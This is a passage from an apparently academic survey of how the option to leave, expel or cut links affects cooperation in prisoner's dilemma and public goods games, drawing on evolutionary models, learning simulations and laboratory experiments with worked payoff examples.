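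The option to leave adds another route to cooperation. In a population where everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves earns the same as the rest, because every new partner also defects. In a population of 100, the descendants of such a mutant have a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by luck alone. If they do, staying after the first round shows that a player hopes to cooperate, because everyone else leaves. Players who defect once, stay if the partner stays, and then cooperate can now invade, however short the matches are.

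These invaders would fail against constant defectors who stay, because they would treat staying as a sign that the partner will cooperate, cooperate themselves, and lose c. They need a population in which defectors already tend to leave.

Graser and colleagues set δ to 0.9, varied b, and measured how long populations remained in universal defection. On average, populations escaped sooner when players could leave. At low values of δ, escaping may make little difference, since no cooperative equilibrium exists and defectors soon return. At higher values, the population can settle into cooperation, and reaching it sooner raises the average level of cooperation.

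### Programs that learn when to leave

In these models, strategies spread because successful players reproduce or others copy them, but a player can also learn from its own payoffs. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated twenty programs that kept a running estimate of what each choice earned and mostly picked the best. The programs first learned to defect, then to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, and only after that to cooperate, which they eventually did about 85 percent of the time. When the simulation paired them at random in every round, they learned to defect. These programs could see a new partner's last move, which amounts to a short public record. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information. Most programs then learned to defect against a new partner,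 stay whatever the partner did in that first round, and cooperate afterwards. Many of them left partners who defected later. Cooperation settled at about 75 percent. It was only about 60 percent when the programs could learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, because most of them then defected in the second round too. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* shows mathematically why such learning can fail to get started. In its model, each program has its own probability of cooperating, which it adjusts in the direction that has raised its payoff. When pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, the average program becomes more cooperative only if these probabilities differ enough. If all the programs are equally likely to cooperate, a new partner is no better or worse than the old one, so leaving cannot sort cooperators from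 defectors.

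## Leaving a group

A player who leaves a defector in a two-player game loses only that partner, but a player who leaves a group also loses its cooperators and may cause the group to end. For example, if a singer quits a trio because one member never rehearses, the other good singer has nothing to perform.

The difficulty appears in the common-pot game with only three players. Suppose the pot grows by a factor of r = 1.8 and a defector keeps the point it does not put in.

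| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | – |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 |

Each point a player puts in the pot returns only 0.6 to that player, so defecting always earns more in a single round. Suppose one of the three players defects and anyone can leave for an outside payoff of 1. A cooperator who stays earns 1.2, so it loses 0.2 a round by leaving. If it leaves and the other two carry on, the remaining cooperator's payoff drops from 1.2 to 0.9 and the defector's from 2.2 to 1.9. Out-for-Tat never leaves a player worse off against a constant defector in a pair as long as the outside payoff is at least 1, but in this group it can hurt both the player who uses it and the other cooperator.

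### Exit and punishment among three players

After their two-person tournament of 1992, Congleton and Vanberg ran round-robin tournaments of a three-person prisoner's dilemma with exit. They found that exit let players leave teams that were not working, which raised the potential gains from cooperation and lowered those from free-riding. Programs that cooperated conditionally and never defected could earn the highest average payoff. In shorter ventures, however, success depended on punishment, especially punishment aimed at a particular member.

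The likely reason is that leaving hurts a defector only in later rounds. Suppose the outside payoff in the example is raised to 1.5, so that players do better by leaving a group with one defector, and the whole team breaks up after a defection. A player who defects in the first round earns 2.2 and then 1.5 in each later round. The total is 3.7 over two rounds, against 3.6 for steady cooperation, and 5.2 over three rounds, against 5.4. The threat of exit therefore deters defection only if the venture lasts at least three rounds. A fine of more than 0.4 wipes out the gain in the round when the player defects, even if that is the only round.

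A player who can't punish a specific member can retaliate only by keeping its own point. If one player defects and a second defects in reply, the first loses 0.6, but so does the innocent third player. The third may then see the second as another defector and stop contributing too. Fining a single member avoids this, and even a program that never defects can do it.

Exit and punishment can also interfere with each other. Bednar's *Valuing Exit Options* (2006) models a federal union that relies on punishment to make its member governments comply. If leaving is moderately attractive, a government can secede instead of accepting its punishment, so compliance falls and every government is worse off. Payoffs rise only if leaving is better than membership. The same problem arises in the three-person game, where an outside payoff of 1.5 makes membership worth only 0.3 a round to a cooperator. A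 member who defects with one round left, and plans to cooperate in that round, will leave rather than pay a fine above 0.3. The largest fine it would pay is therefore smaller than the 0.4 it gained by defecting.

### Who wants to leave

In any group a defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator, so cooperators should leave first. In a group of three with one defector and an outside payoff of 1.5, both cooperators gain by leaving, while the defector would like everyone to stay. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, derived this prediction for self-interested players, assuming that a person who leaves is no longer affected by what the group does. A group or community should then lose its cooperators when people can leave.

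Their experiments did not support this. Cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors left more. Cooperators did expect more cooperation from their group, but Orbell and colleagues considered and rejected this as the explanation. They concluded that cooperators often stayed even when leaving would have earned them more, because of the same ethical concern for the group that had presumably led them to cooperate.

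This fits poorly with Vanberg and Congleton's moral program, because the people who came closest to it in not defecting were not as ready to leave. Their loyalty helps groups, since members who stay keep contributing. But it also gives a defector more to exploit, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would last through many rounds of exploitation.

### Expelling the defector

Cooperators who want to stay together would do better to make the defector leave. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen (1989) asked when a group of self-interested players would do this, given that expelling a member usually hurts the group too. They introduce the problem with a parable about a tribe that hunts together. A man who skipped the hunt argues that the tribe should forget the matter because everyone will eat better tomorrow if he comes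 along, but the tribe expels him at once.

Each round of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model has two phases. First, every member may vote to expel any other member, and one vote is enough. Then the remaining members play the group dilemma. An expelled player sits out that round, gets a lower payoff than members get when they all defect, and may return in the next round. The strategy they call Banishment is to cooperate in every round but the last, defect in the last, and vote to expel anyone who has just broken the rule. Failing to vote against a rule-breaker also breaks the rule.

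Suppose the three-person game lasts three rounds, and an expelled player loses half a point. All three defect in the last round, as they would without expulsion, and earn 1 each. A member who follows the rule earns 1.8 + 1.8 + 1 = 4.6. One who defects in the second round misses the third and earns 1.8 + 2.2 − 0.5 = 3.5. One who defects in the first round misses the second, returns for the third, and earns 2.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.7. Cooperation therefore lasts through the second round, even though everyone knows when the game will end.

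Expulsion is credible in the last round because nobody will cooperate then, so the remaining members lose nothing when the group shrinks. In earlier rounds they lose some payoff, since Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that each extra cooperator raises everyone's payoff. But a member who spares a defector gains little, because all members share the benefit of a larger group, while that member alone bears the penalty for not voting.

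This argument assumes that group size doesn't matter when everybody defects. If members still did better in a larger group, they would keep the offender in the last round, and the threat of expulsion would then fail in earlier rounds too. A direct cost of expulsion, such as a tax to pay for a prison, has the same effect. A direct gain, such as the offender's property, would tempt members to expel people who had done nothing wrong. Even without these complications, members are indifferent about expelling someone in the last round, and always defecting and never expelling anyone is also an equilibrium. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", a small pleasure in punishing wrongdoers, solves both problems and makes Banishment the only equilibrium. It can also outweigh small costs of expulsion.

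For expulsion to deter defection, being outside must also be worse than being in a group of defectors, by more than the cost of cooperating. The moral program needs nearly the reverse, since threatening to leave is credible only if being outside is at least as good as mutual defection. Expulsion therefore suits a villager with nowhere else to go, while exit suits a trader with alternatives. Neither helps firms that have agreed to keep prices high. They usually cannot expel a price-cutter, and if they could, they would also gain from expelling a firm that kept to the agreement.

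Expulsion can enforce a bad custom just as well as a good one. In an example by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six people play two rounds. Each earns 100 per round if they all do the sensible thing and 25 if they all follow the custom. Without expulsion, they would do the sensible thing twice and earn 200 each. If members expel anyone who breaks the custom, and expulsion costs that person 150, they all follow it in the first round and end up with 125 each, because breaking it alone would earn only 40 before the expulsion. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest duelling and refusing to hire black workers as examples of such customs.

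Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, ran a simulation in which players know each other's reputations. Cooperation did not last when groups were open to everyone and players chose whether to join, but it did when a newcomer needed the consent of every member.

### Groups that shrink

Losing members can also remove the incentive to defect. Once fewer than r members are left to share the pot, each gets back more from their own contribution than they put in, as also happens when players sit out.

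Wardil and Amaral's *Cooperation in public goods games* (2018) models this effect alone. Every member plays the next round with a fixed probability w, whatever anyone has done, and players who drop out never come back. The game ends when fewer than two players are left or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Players either always cooperate or always defect. If r was large enough, a single cooperator's strategy took over a population of defectors more often than it would by pure chance, and most often at an intermediate value of w.

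If players nearly always leave, the game ends before the small group has had much time to cooperate. If they nearly always stay, time runs out while the group is still large. For a group of M players and a maximum of n rounds, the best value is roughly

w = (1/M)^(1/(n − 1)),

which on average brings the group down to one member just as time runs out. Ten players with ten rounds should each stay with probability 0.77, and with a hundred rounds, 0.98. The advice that groups should not stay together too long therefore depends on the time limit. Without one, Wardil and Amaral found, cooperators do best by staying.

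Nobody in this model leaves in response to a defection, so leaving does not separate cooperators from defectors. Wardil and Amaral point out that a defector who could choose would never leave. In *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024), members also drift in and out, as groups recruit lone players and lose members one by one. Free-riders disappeared for some costs and rates of drift, but the paper used a milder dilemma, the snowdrift game, in which cooperating brings a reward as well as a cost.

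### When only uniform groups stay together

Křivan and Cressman (2020) found in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* that sorting works differently in groups than in pairs. In their model, each player always cooperates or always defects. After each round any member can leave, which dissolves the group and sends all its members to a pool, where new groups form at random. Groups that nobody leaves break up by chance after τ rounds on average. Players of the same type use the same rule for leaving.

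Take groups of three with r at 1.8 and τ at 5, in a population with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Once the groups have settled, three leaving rules give these results:

| Which groups stay together | Three cooperators | Two | One | None | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Only groups of three cooperators | 23% | 22% | 36% | 19% | 1.34 | 1.46 |
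| Only groups of three cooperators or three defectors | 31% | 19% | 19% | 31% | 1.50 | 1.30 |

Under the middle rule, which Out-for-Tat suggests, any defection breaks up the group. This helps cooperators, but with these numbers they still need an r of at least 2 to survive at any starting share. If groups of defectors also stay together, an r of 1.5 is enough. At 1.8 the population then settles at 88 percent cooperators if they start above 12 percent, and the average player earns 1.70.

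The difference comes from what happens to groups of three defectors. Under the middle rule, they go straight back to the pool, where they may meet cooperators. Under the last rule, they stay together, earning 1 point a round, which leaves fewer defectors in the pool for others to meet.

Mixed groups can break up because cooperators leave any group that contains a defector, or because defectors leave any group that contains a cooperator. Křivan and Cressman stress the second possibility and compare it to xenophobia. But a defector who left a group with two cooperators would give up a payoff of 2.2, the highest in the game.

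Whichever side does the leaving, the weak point is that defectors must also be willing to stay with each other. At the 88 percent mixture, a defector who left other defectors and drew a new group every round would average 1.89, while everyone else earns 1.70. Such defectors would spread, the last rule would turn into the middle one, and at an r of 1.8 cooperation would then die out. Křivan and Cressman acknowledge that their equilibria may not hold when more strategies compete. Their result is best read as a description of which groups should last if cooperation is the aim, which an outside authority might be able to arrange. It does not show that self-interested defectors would choose to stay together.

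Keeping only uniform groups together is also not always the best rule. Křivan and Cressman judged rules for larger groups mainly by the lowest r at which cooperators can persist. Keeping only uniform groups together is best for groups of four if τ is at least 5, for groups of five if it is at least 17, and for groups of six if it is at least 50. When groups of five last five rounds, it is better if those with a single defector stay together too. With τ at 5 and the best rule for each size, the lowest r rises from 1.2 for pairs to 2 for groups of four and 4.72 for groups of ten. Divided by group size, these values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.47, so contributors to a large group still have to get back about half of each point they contribute.

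### How many defectors to tolerate

A player in a large group can also wait for several defectors before leaving. Among such rules for groups of four with τ = 5, Křivan and Cressman found that tolerating no defectors works at the lowest r, 2.57, and leads to the most cooperation. Above r = 2.88, however, cooperation can take hold from a smaller starting share of cooperators if players tolerate one defector, and above r = 3.11 if they tolerate two.

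Qu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Group Cohesion Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Game*, let players' tolerance for defectors evolve. In their groups of five, a player leaves if the number of defectors among the other four exceeds its limit. They compared two versions of the game. In one, the whole group breaks up when any member leaves or dies. In the other, the players who want to stay remain together and fill the empty places with single players from the pool.

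Defectors took over in both versions when the expected lifetime was 20 rounds, and cooperators took over in both when it was 1,000. The versions differed most at 200 rounds, where more than half of the population cooperated if the stayers kept together but only about 30 percent did if they scattered. Keeping the stayers together leaves fewer single players in the pool, so cooperators who have just left a defector are more likely to meet each other. Among the successful cooperators, those who tolerated one defector spread first because they settled sooner, but those who tolerated none then overtook them.

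Where defectors won, the most successful ones left groups of only defectors and stayed in any group with at least one cooperator. Křivan and Cressman's best rule requires the opposite behaviour.

When players make mistakes, leaving after any defection breaks up groups of cooperators quickly. If each of five cooperators defects by accident in 5 percent of rounds, at least one of them defects in more than a fifth of rounds, and a group whose members tolerate no defections lasts 4.4 rounds on average. If they tolerate one defection per round, it lasts about 44.

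Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, simulated two ways of holding such groups together. In the first, members feel an attachment to the group that raises their tolerance by a random amount, regardless of what has happened. In the second, a dissatisfied member may look back at the previous round and stay if it was satisfactory. Attachment reduced cooperation, and only about 10 percent of players cooperated when attachment was strongest. Looking back increased cooperation, especially when players always did it. In both cases, the cooperators who tolerated one defector did best.

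Attachment fails because it protects a constant defector as much as a cooperator who defected by mistake. Members can tell the two apart by looking back at earlier rounds. At the same error rate, a new group of five cooperators who always look back, and otherwise forgive nothing, lasts about 20 rounds. But a group with a constant defector has no satisfactory round to look back on, so its members leave immediately.

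## Experiments with people who can leave

In the models, players leave defectors because a programmer wrote that rule or because selection favoured it. People in laboratory experiments leave defectors only some of the time. Whether the option to leave makes them more cooperative depends on what the researchers compare it with and on what a person gets by leaving.

### Tied pairs, free pairs and strangers

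Zhang and colleagues tested the idea behind their model on 264 students at Beijing Normal University in April 2015. The students played anonymously on computers, and the payoffs amounted to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. There were five groups. In one, partners had to stay together until chance separated them, which happened after each round with probability 1/6. In another, everyone got a new partner every round. In the remaining three, chance separated pairs at the same rate, but either partner could also end the match, after which both got new partners. The students knew that the session would stop at random between rounds 60 and 80, so the researchers analysed only the first 60.

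The share of moves in which students cooperated was:

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 | All 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the partner | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Free to leave | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partner every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

Students who were free to leave cooperated 16 points less than tied pairs and 24 points more than strangers. They differed from the tied students only in being able to leave, so the 16-point loss is the effect of adding an exit to the ordinary repeated game, as Vanberg and Congleton did. The 24-point gain over strangers, who differed only in being unable to stay together, is evidence that it helps to be able to keep a good partner.

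The right baseline depends on the current arrangement. Pairs who had to stay together are the right comparison for a proposal to let tenants break a lease early. If a firm hires new day labourers every morning and is considering letting good matches continue, the strangers are the better baseline.

Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already made both comparisons, using a card game called Trump. They distinguished dependence, how much players rely on each other for future help, from selectivity, the ability to play with a partner one wants. Players with an exit option were less dependent and more selective than players who could not leave. Dependence and selectivity each increased cooperation, but for different reasons and in different players, and the exit option did not change the overall cooperation rate. Their second experiment compared the exit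 option with a forced change of partners. There, the option increased selectivity without reducing dependence, and cooperation rose, but only among people who played defensively.

So neither experiment found a gain over tied pairs, although Boone and Macy found no loss either.

### Why people cooperated less than simulated players

In simulations by Graser and colleagues, by contrast, the option to leave raised cooperation by 42 percent on average. Payoffs alone don't explain the difference, because the simulations covered payoffs close to those in the Beijing experiment.

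One likely reason is the starting level of cooperation. In the simulations, part of the gain came from shortening the periods when everybody defected. The tied students in Beijing cooperated in 64 percent of moves in their first ten rounds, so they had no such period to shorten. Tied pairs also played six rounds together on average, which is long enough for retaliation to work when b is three times c. We can't tell from a 60-round session what would happen to a population in which cooperation had collapsed.

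The students also sorted themselves much less sharply than the model's players do. They chose to stay with 92 percent of partners who had just cooperated, and with 53 percent of partners who had just defected. Zhang and colleagues classified 85 percent of them as people who left defectors significantly more often than they left cooperators, so nearly everyone leaned the right way, but few did it consistently. The share of pairs that the students themselves broke up after a round was:

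| What the pair had just done | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 10% | 0% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 56% | 100% |
| Both defected | 67% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the 56 percent cooperation they observed and the 82 percent their model predicts to bad pairs that stayed together. The pair count behind that prediction also gives a rough estimate of how much these pairs mattered. Suppose that each player always makes the same move and that pairs break up at the students' rates, plus a 1/6 chance of forced breakup. At 56 percent cooperators, a cooperator then meets another cooperator in about 65 percent of rounds, and a defector meets one in about 45 percent. Assortment, the difference between these two rates, is only about 0.2, and no other mixture raises it much above that. Cooperators need an assortment of c/b, or one third, to earn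 as much as defectors.

On this estimate, a cooperator earned about 0.94 points a round and a defector about 1.35. Zhang and colleagues report earnings only by group, so readers can't check this directly. The real gap was probably smaller, because many students answered defection with defection, which gave defectors fewer rounds in which to exploit anyone. But cooperation held steady for 60 rounds even though the sorting looks too weak to support it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that opting out alone is enough for cooperation and defection to coexist. That is true of their model, but in the experiment retaliation probably also helped sustain cooperation.

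Some students seem to have used the exit to exploit others. Students who had just defected on a cooperator left in 35 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent after mutual cooperation. Some of these defectors may not have planned to defect and leave, but left because they expected their partner to retaliate. Either way, both the cooperator and the defector returned to the pool.

Tied students earned an average of 98 yuan, the three groups who could leave earned between 79 and 83, and the strangers earned 83, although they cooperated least. In a donation game with these payoffs, the average player earns 2 points a round times the cooperation rate, so the students who could leave should have earned about 1.12 points a round and the strangers 0.64. The mismatch probably arose because the groups played different numbers of rounds, between 65 and 80, and the researchers paid for total points.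 The earnings are therefore weak evidence about which arrangement was better.

The tied students were a single group, as were the strangers, and the five groups averaged 53 students each. Players within a group influence one another, so a group that happens to start well may go on doing well. Zhang and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant, but a second tied group would be more reassuring than a smaller p-value from the same groups.

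### A fixed payoff for walking away

Wilson and Wu found more cooperation with an exit than without one, the opposite of the Beijing result. In their experiment, 291 participants from the University of Pittsburgh played the joint project game described earlier, in which partners see only whether the project succeeded. Each person played with two partners at once, and each match continued with probability 4/5 after every round. On average, each partner earned $1.47 a round when both cooperated and $1.15 when both defected; when only one defected, the defector earned $1.75 and the cooperator $0.75.

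In most sessions, either partner could end the partnership for good. Both then received the same fixed amount for every remaining round, and Wilson and Wu varied this amount from $0.75 to $1.35:

| Payoff per round after leaving | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation over rounds 1–5 | Pairs still together, rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to leave | 49% | 42% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 63% | 57% | 97% |
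| $0.85 | 63% | 54% | 98% |
| $0.95 | 83% | 71% | 94% |
| $1.05 | 63% | 47% | 75% |
| $1.15 | 51% | 44% | 79% |
| $1.25 | 60% | 47% | 76% |
| $1.35 | 53% | 41% | 74% |

The figures for cooperation over five rounds include the rounds after a pair had split, when neither player could cooperate. The rows for $0.85, $0.95 and $1.05 come from one session of 16 people, and those for $1.15 and $1.35 come from another session of 16, so the peak at $0.95 may be chance.

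Across all sessions with an exit, 62.6 percent of first moves were cooperative, compared with 48.5 percent without one. Two differences from Beijing probably explain the gain. First, a person who left in Pittsburgh got a fixed payoff and had no new partner to exploit until the next match, which started at the same time for everyone. Second, tied partners who can see only whether a project succeeded retaliate poorly because they can't be sure that anyone defected. Tied pairs cooperated in only 42 percent of moves in Pittsburgh, compared with 72 percent in Beijing, so an exit had much more room to raise cooperation in Pittsburgh.

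The gain in cooperation from having an exit shrank with experience when leaving paid well. In the sessions where leaving paid more than a dollar, first-round cooperation fell from about 70 percent at the start to 54 percent in the last ten matches. The sessions without an exit ended just above 50 percent. Where leaving paid less than a dollar, cooperation was still 63 percent in the last ten matches.

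The size of the payoff for leaving mainly affected how people punished. People who had cooperated and then seen the project fail left in 4 percent of cases when leaving paid less than a dollar, and in 27 percent when it paid more. At the lower payoffs they mostly stayed, and defected if they punished at all. Wilson and Wu also estimated which strategies people were using. When leaving paid more than a dollar, about a third used a strategy that involves leaving, compared with 5 percent when it paid less, and Grim disappeared. This is roughly what theory predicts.

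But people started leaving too early. Mutual defection paid an average of $1.15 a round, so leaving for $1.05 cost them an average of 10 cents a round. People began to leave in large numbers when the payment for leaving was around $1.00, the least a defecting player could earn in a round. Wilson and Wu suggest that some may have preferred a certain $1.05 to a gamble with a slightly higher average.

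This mistake reduced pairs' earnings. Wilson and Wu measured a pair's joint earnings on a scale where mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 100. Pairs averaged 47 when leaving paid less than a dollar. The score dropped to about 24 at $1.05, then rose by about 10 points for every further ten cents because people who had left were earning more. At $1.35, the only equilibrium is for someone to leave in the first round, which would have scored 62.5, but pairs averaged 54.6. Compared with having no exit, joint earnings were higher at four of the seven payoffs, lower at $1.05, and about the same at the other two. Joint earnings don't show which partner did better.

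In further sessions, Wilson and Wu gave the partners different amounts after a split. When the person who ended the match got $1.25 and the other got $0.75, the great majority left at the first opportunity, although this gave them less on average than defecting on each other forever. When the person who was left got the larger amount, fewer people left, but more defected while matched and they were less likely to return to cooperation. A rule that gave $1.25 to whichever partner had cooperated more and $0.75 to the other produced the most cooperation and the highest joint earnings of any arrangement they tried, and people rarely left under it. This rule protected the cooperator at the defector's expense, which an equal payoff cannot do, but it requires a judge who knows what each partner did, and the partners in this game did not know that themselves.

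### Who has to agree to play

Whether a player can leave can also depend on the partner's wishes. Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had students in Barcelona play in groups of seven, each against the six others at the same time, in ten matches of ten rounds. T, R, P and S were 7, 5, −1 and −6, and a pair that did not play got 0. In one version the students had to play. In the second, "unilateral choice", a pair played if at least one of them wanted to. In the third, "mutual choice", a pair played only if both wanted to. Three groups played each version.

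| | Tied | One is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Defected | 64% | 26% | 20% |
| Did not play | – | 36% | 54% |
| Cooperation in games actually played | 36% | 58% | 51% |

Mutual and unilateral choice both raised the cooperation rate in the games that were played. As a share of all possible games, cooperation fell by about a third under mutual choice and did not change under unilateral choice. Defection fell more than cooperation did, because some pairs did not play.

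Hauk and Nagel call unilateral choice the best system because a cooperator whose partner has given up can still insist on playing and show good intentions, whereas under mutual choice the pair stops playing as soon as one of them gives up. We can also roughly estimate earnings from the table. If no pair had ever made different moves, the average student would have earned 1.16 points per possible game when tied, 1.64 under unilateral choice and 1.05 under mutual choice. Each game between a cooperator and a defector lowers this estimate by 1.5 points, averaged over the two players. Students therefore probably earned the most under unilateral choice, and the other two conditions are too close to rank. However, a defector can also insist on playing under unilateral choice, so a cooperator who wants to get away may be unable to.

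The rule is useful for research because some people who wanted to stay out had to play anyway. In 1993, Orbell and Dawes had to infer what people who sat out would have done, but Hauk and Nagel could observe it. People who had to play against their wishes defected in 81 percent of these games, compared with 24 percent for people who had chosen to play. Hauk and Nagel conclude that people who intend to defect are more likely to stay out.

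This doesn't quite prove that the exit attracts defectors, because somebody who has been cheated may decline to play and then, if forced into the game, defect in self-defence. Students knew how their partner had behaved earlier in the match, and they tried to opt out 68 percent of the time after mutual defection but only 2 percent of the time after mutual cooperation. Hauk and Nagel say a single-round game would be a cleaner test. After a round in which one student cooperated and the other defected, the defector tried to leave about as often as the cooperator, in 49 and 48 percent of cases. The rates in Beijing were also close, at 35 and 33 percent.

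The tied and mutual-choice results came from an earlier experiment, Hauk (1999), *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*. Hauk called a relationship cooperative if both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row. Among pairs that played for at least half the match, cooperative relationships were always more common when students could leave than when they were tied. But as a share of all possible pairs, cooperative relationships were less common when students could leave from the fourth match on. Students learned to exclude defectors so quickly that some pairs never got as far as cooperating.

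Hauk also tried a version in which mutual defection paid +1, so that opting out for 0 was worse than staying and defecting. In theory, players should ignore such an option, but 18 of the 21 students used it at some point. Seven of them sat out the first round of a match and began cooperating in the second, which showed a partner that they were willing to give up points and so might leave if the partner defected. In one of the three groups, nearly all the cooperation began this way. This is the closest these experiments come to the openings in equilibrium models where players give up points, and the students appear to have come up with it themselves.

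### More cooperation and lower earnings

Letting people leave can raise the cooperation rate among those who play while lowering total earnings. Suppose 200 people, half of whom cooperate and half of whom defect, are paired at random for a game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If everyone has to play, they earn 450 points in total. Now suppose either partner can call off the game, which gives both 2 points, and that 60 of the defectors and 20 of the cooperators would do so. The cooperation rate among the 120 people willing to play is 67 percent, up from 50 percent, but only 36 of the 100 pairs play, and the total falls to 440 points. If calling off the game gave each partner 1 point, the total would fall to 312.

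Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, had the same people play similar games with and without an exit. They argued that earlier researchers agreed that an exit helps cooperation but had hardly examined its effect on welfare, the two players' combined outcome. Welfare was generally lower when people could exit. The size of the drop depended on the stakes, on whether the two players had equal payoffs, and on how sharply their interests conflicted. Using the same people in both conditions is a strength because it rules out the possibility that one group was nicer than the other.

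Joint earnings rose at four of Wilson and Wu's seven payoffs, so a loss is not inevitable. Their sessions and the example above suggest that leaving costs people money when they do it often, and when it pays little more than the defection they are escaping. A threat to leave seems to cost nothing if nobody carries it out.

### Cutting links in a network

People usually have several partners at once, so they can drop one and keep the others. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, recruited people online and put them into networks averaging 20 players, with a fifth of all possible links in place at the start. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe the game in detail. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour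 100 points, or paid and gave nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

Rand and colleagues compared four arrangements. In one, links between players stayed fixed, and in another, the researchers reshuffled them at random every round. In the other two, players could change some of their links. After each round, the computer picked 10 percent of all pairs in one of these arrangements and 30 percent in the other, and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none.

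Cooperation declined over time when links were fixed, when they were shuffled, and when players could reconsider only 10 percent of pairs. It stayed high when they could reconsider 30 percent. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form links to cooperators, so cooperating brought more and better neighbours. Most early changes added links, but by the fifth round players were forming about as many links as they cut.

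A cooperator earned more than a defector only if it attracted enough additional cooperating neighbours. A cooperator with ten neighbours pays 500 points and, if nine of them cooperate, gets 900 back, for a profit of 400. A defector needs only four cooperating neighbours to earn the same. Rand and colleagues established that the links favoured cooperators, which gives people a reason to cooperate but doesn't by itself show that cooperators earned more than defectors.

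Fixed links did badly here while tied pairs did well in Beijing, probably because each player here made one choice for all its neighbours. Someone who defects to punish one neighbour also punishes the rest, as in the group games, whereas cutting a link punishes only the offender. But this can't be the full explanation. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), people played a separate repeated game with each partner, so they could retaliate against one without hurting the others. They still cooperated more when they could break links than when the network was static.

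What players know about a new partner probably matters as well. A student in Beijing who left a partner got an unknown replacement from a pool with many defectors. Players in the online networks learned what a person had just done before linking to them, so a defector could not hide a recent defection from a new neighbour. In this respect, the online experiment is closer to the models with a shared record than to those with an anonymous pool.

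*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* reports a similar experiment with groups of 24, in which both cooperation and average payoffs rose when players could change partners. Even slow changes had a large effect, which does not fit well with the failure of the 10 percent condition in the earlier study. With ordinary payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided forming links with defectors but seldom cut the links they already had, and cooperation suffered. When the researchers altered the payoffs, cooperators did cut off defectors, and cooperation rose higher and lasted longer. People may need a good reason to end a relationship, even with someone who is cheating them.

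Moving away from bad neighbours seems to work less well than cutting them off. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a partly empty grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma with those nearby. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Cooperators formed clusters, but within a few rounds those at the edge stopped tolerating defectors and the clusters fell apart. Aktipis's simulated players had done well by walking away, but they cooperated with every new neighbour, however often the last one had cheated them.
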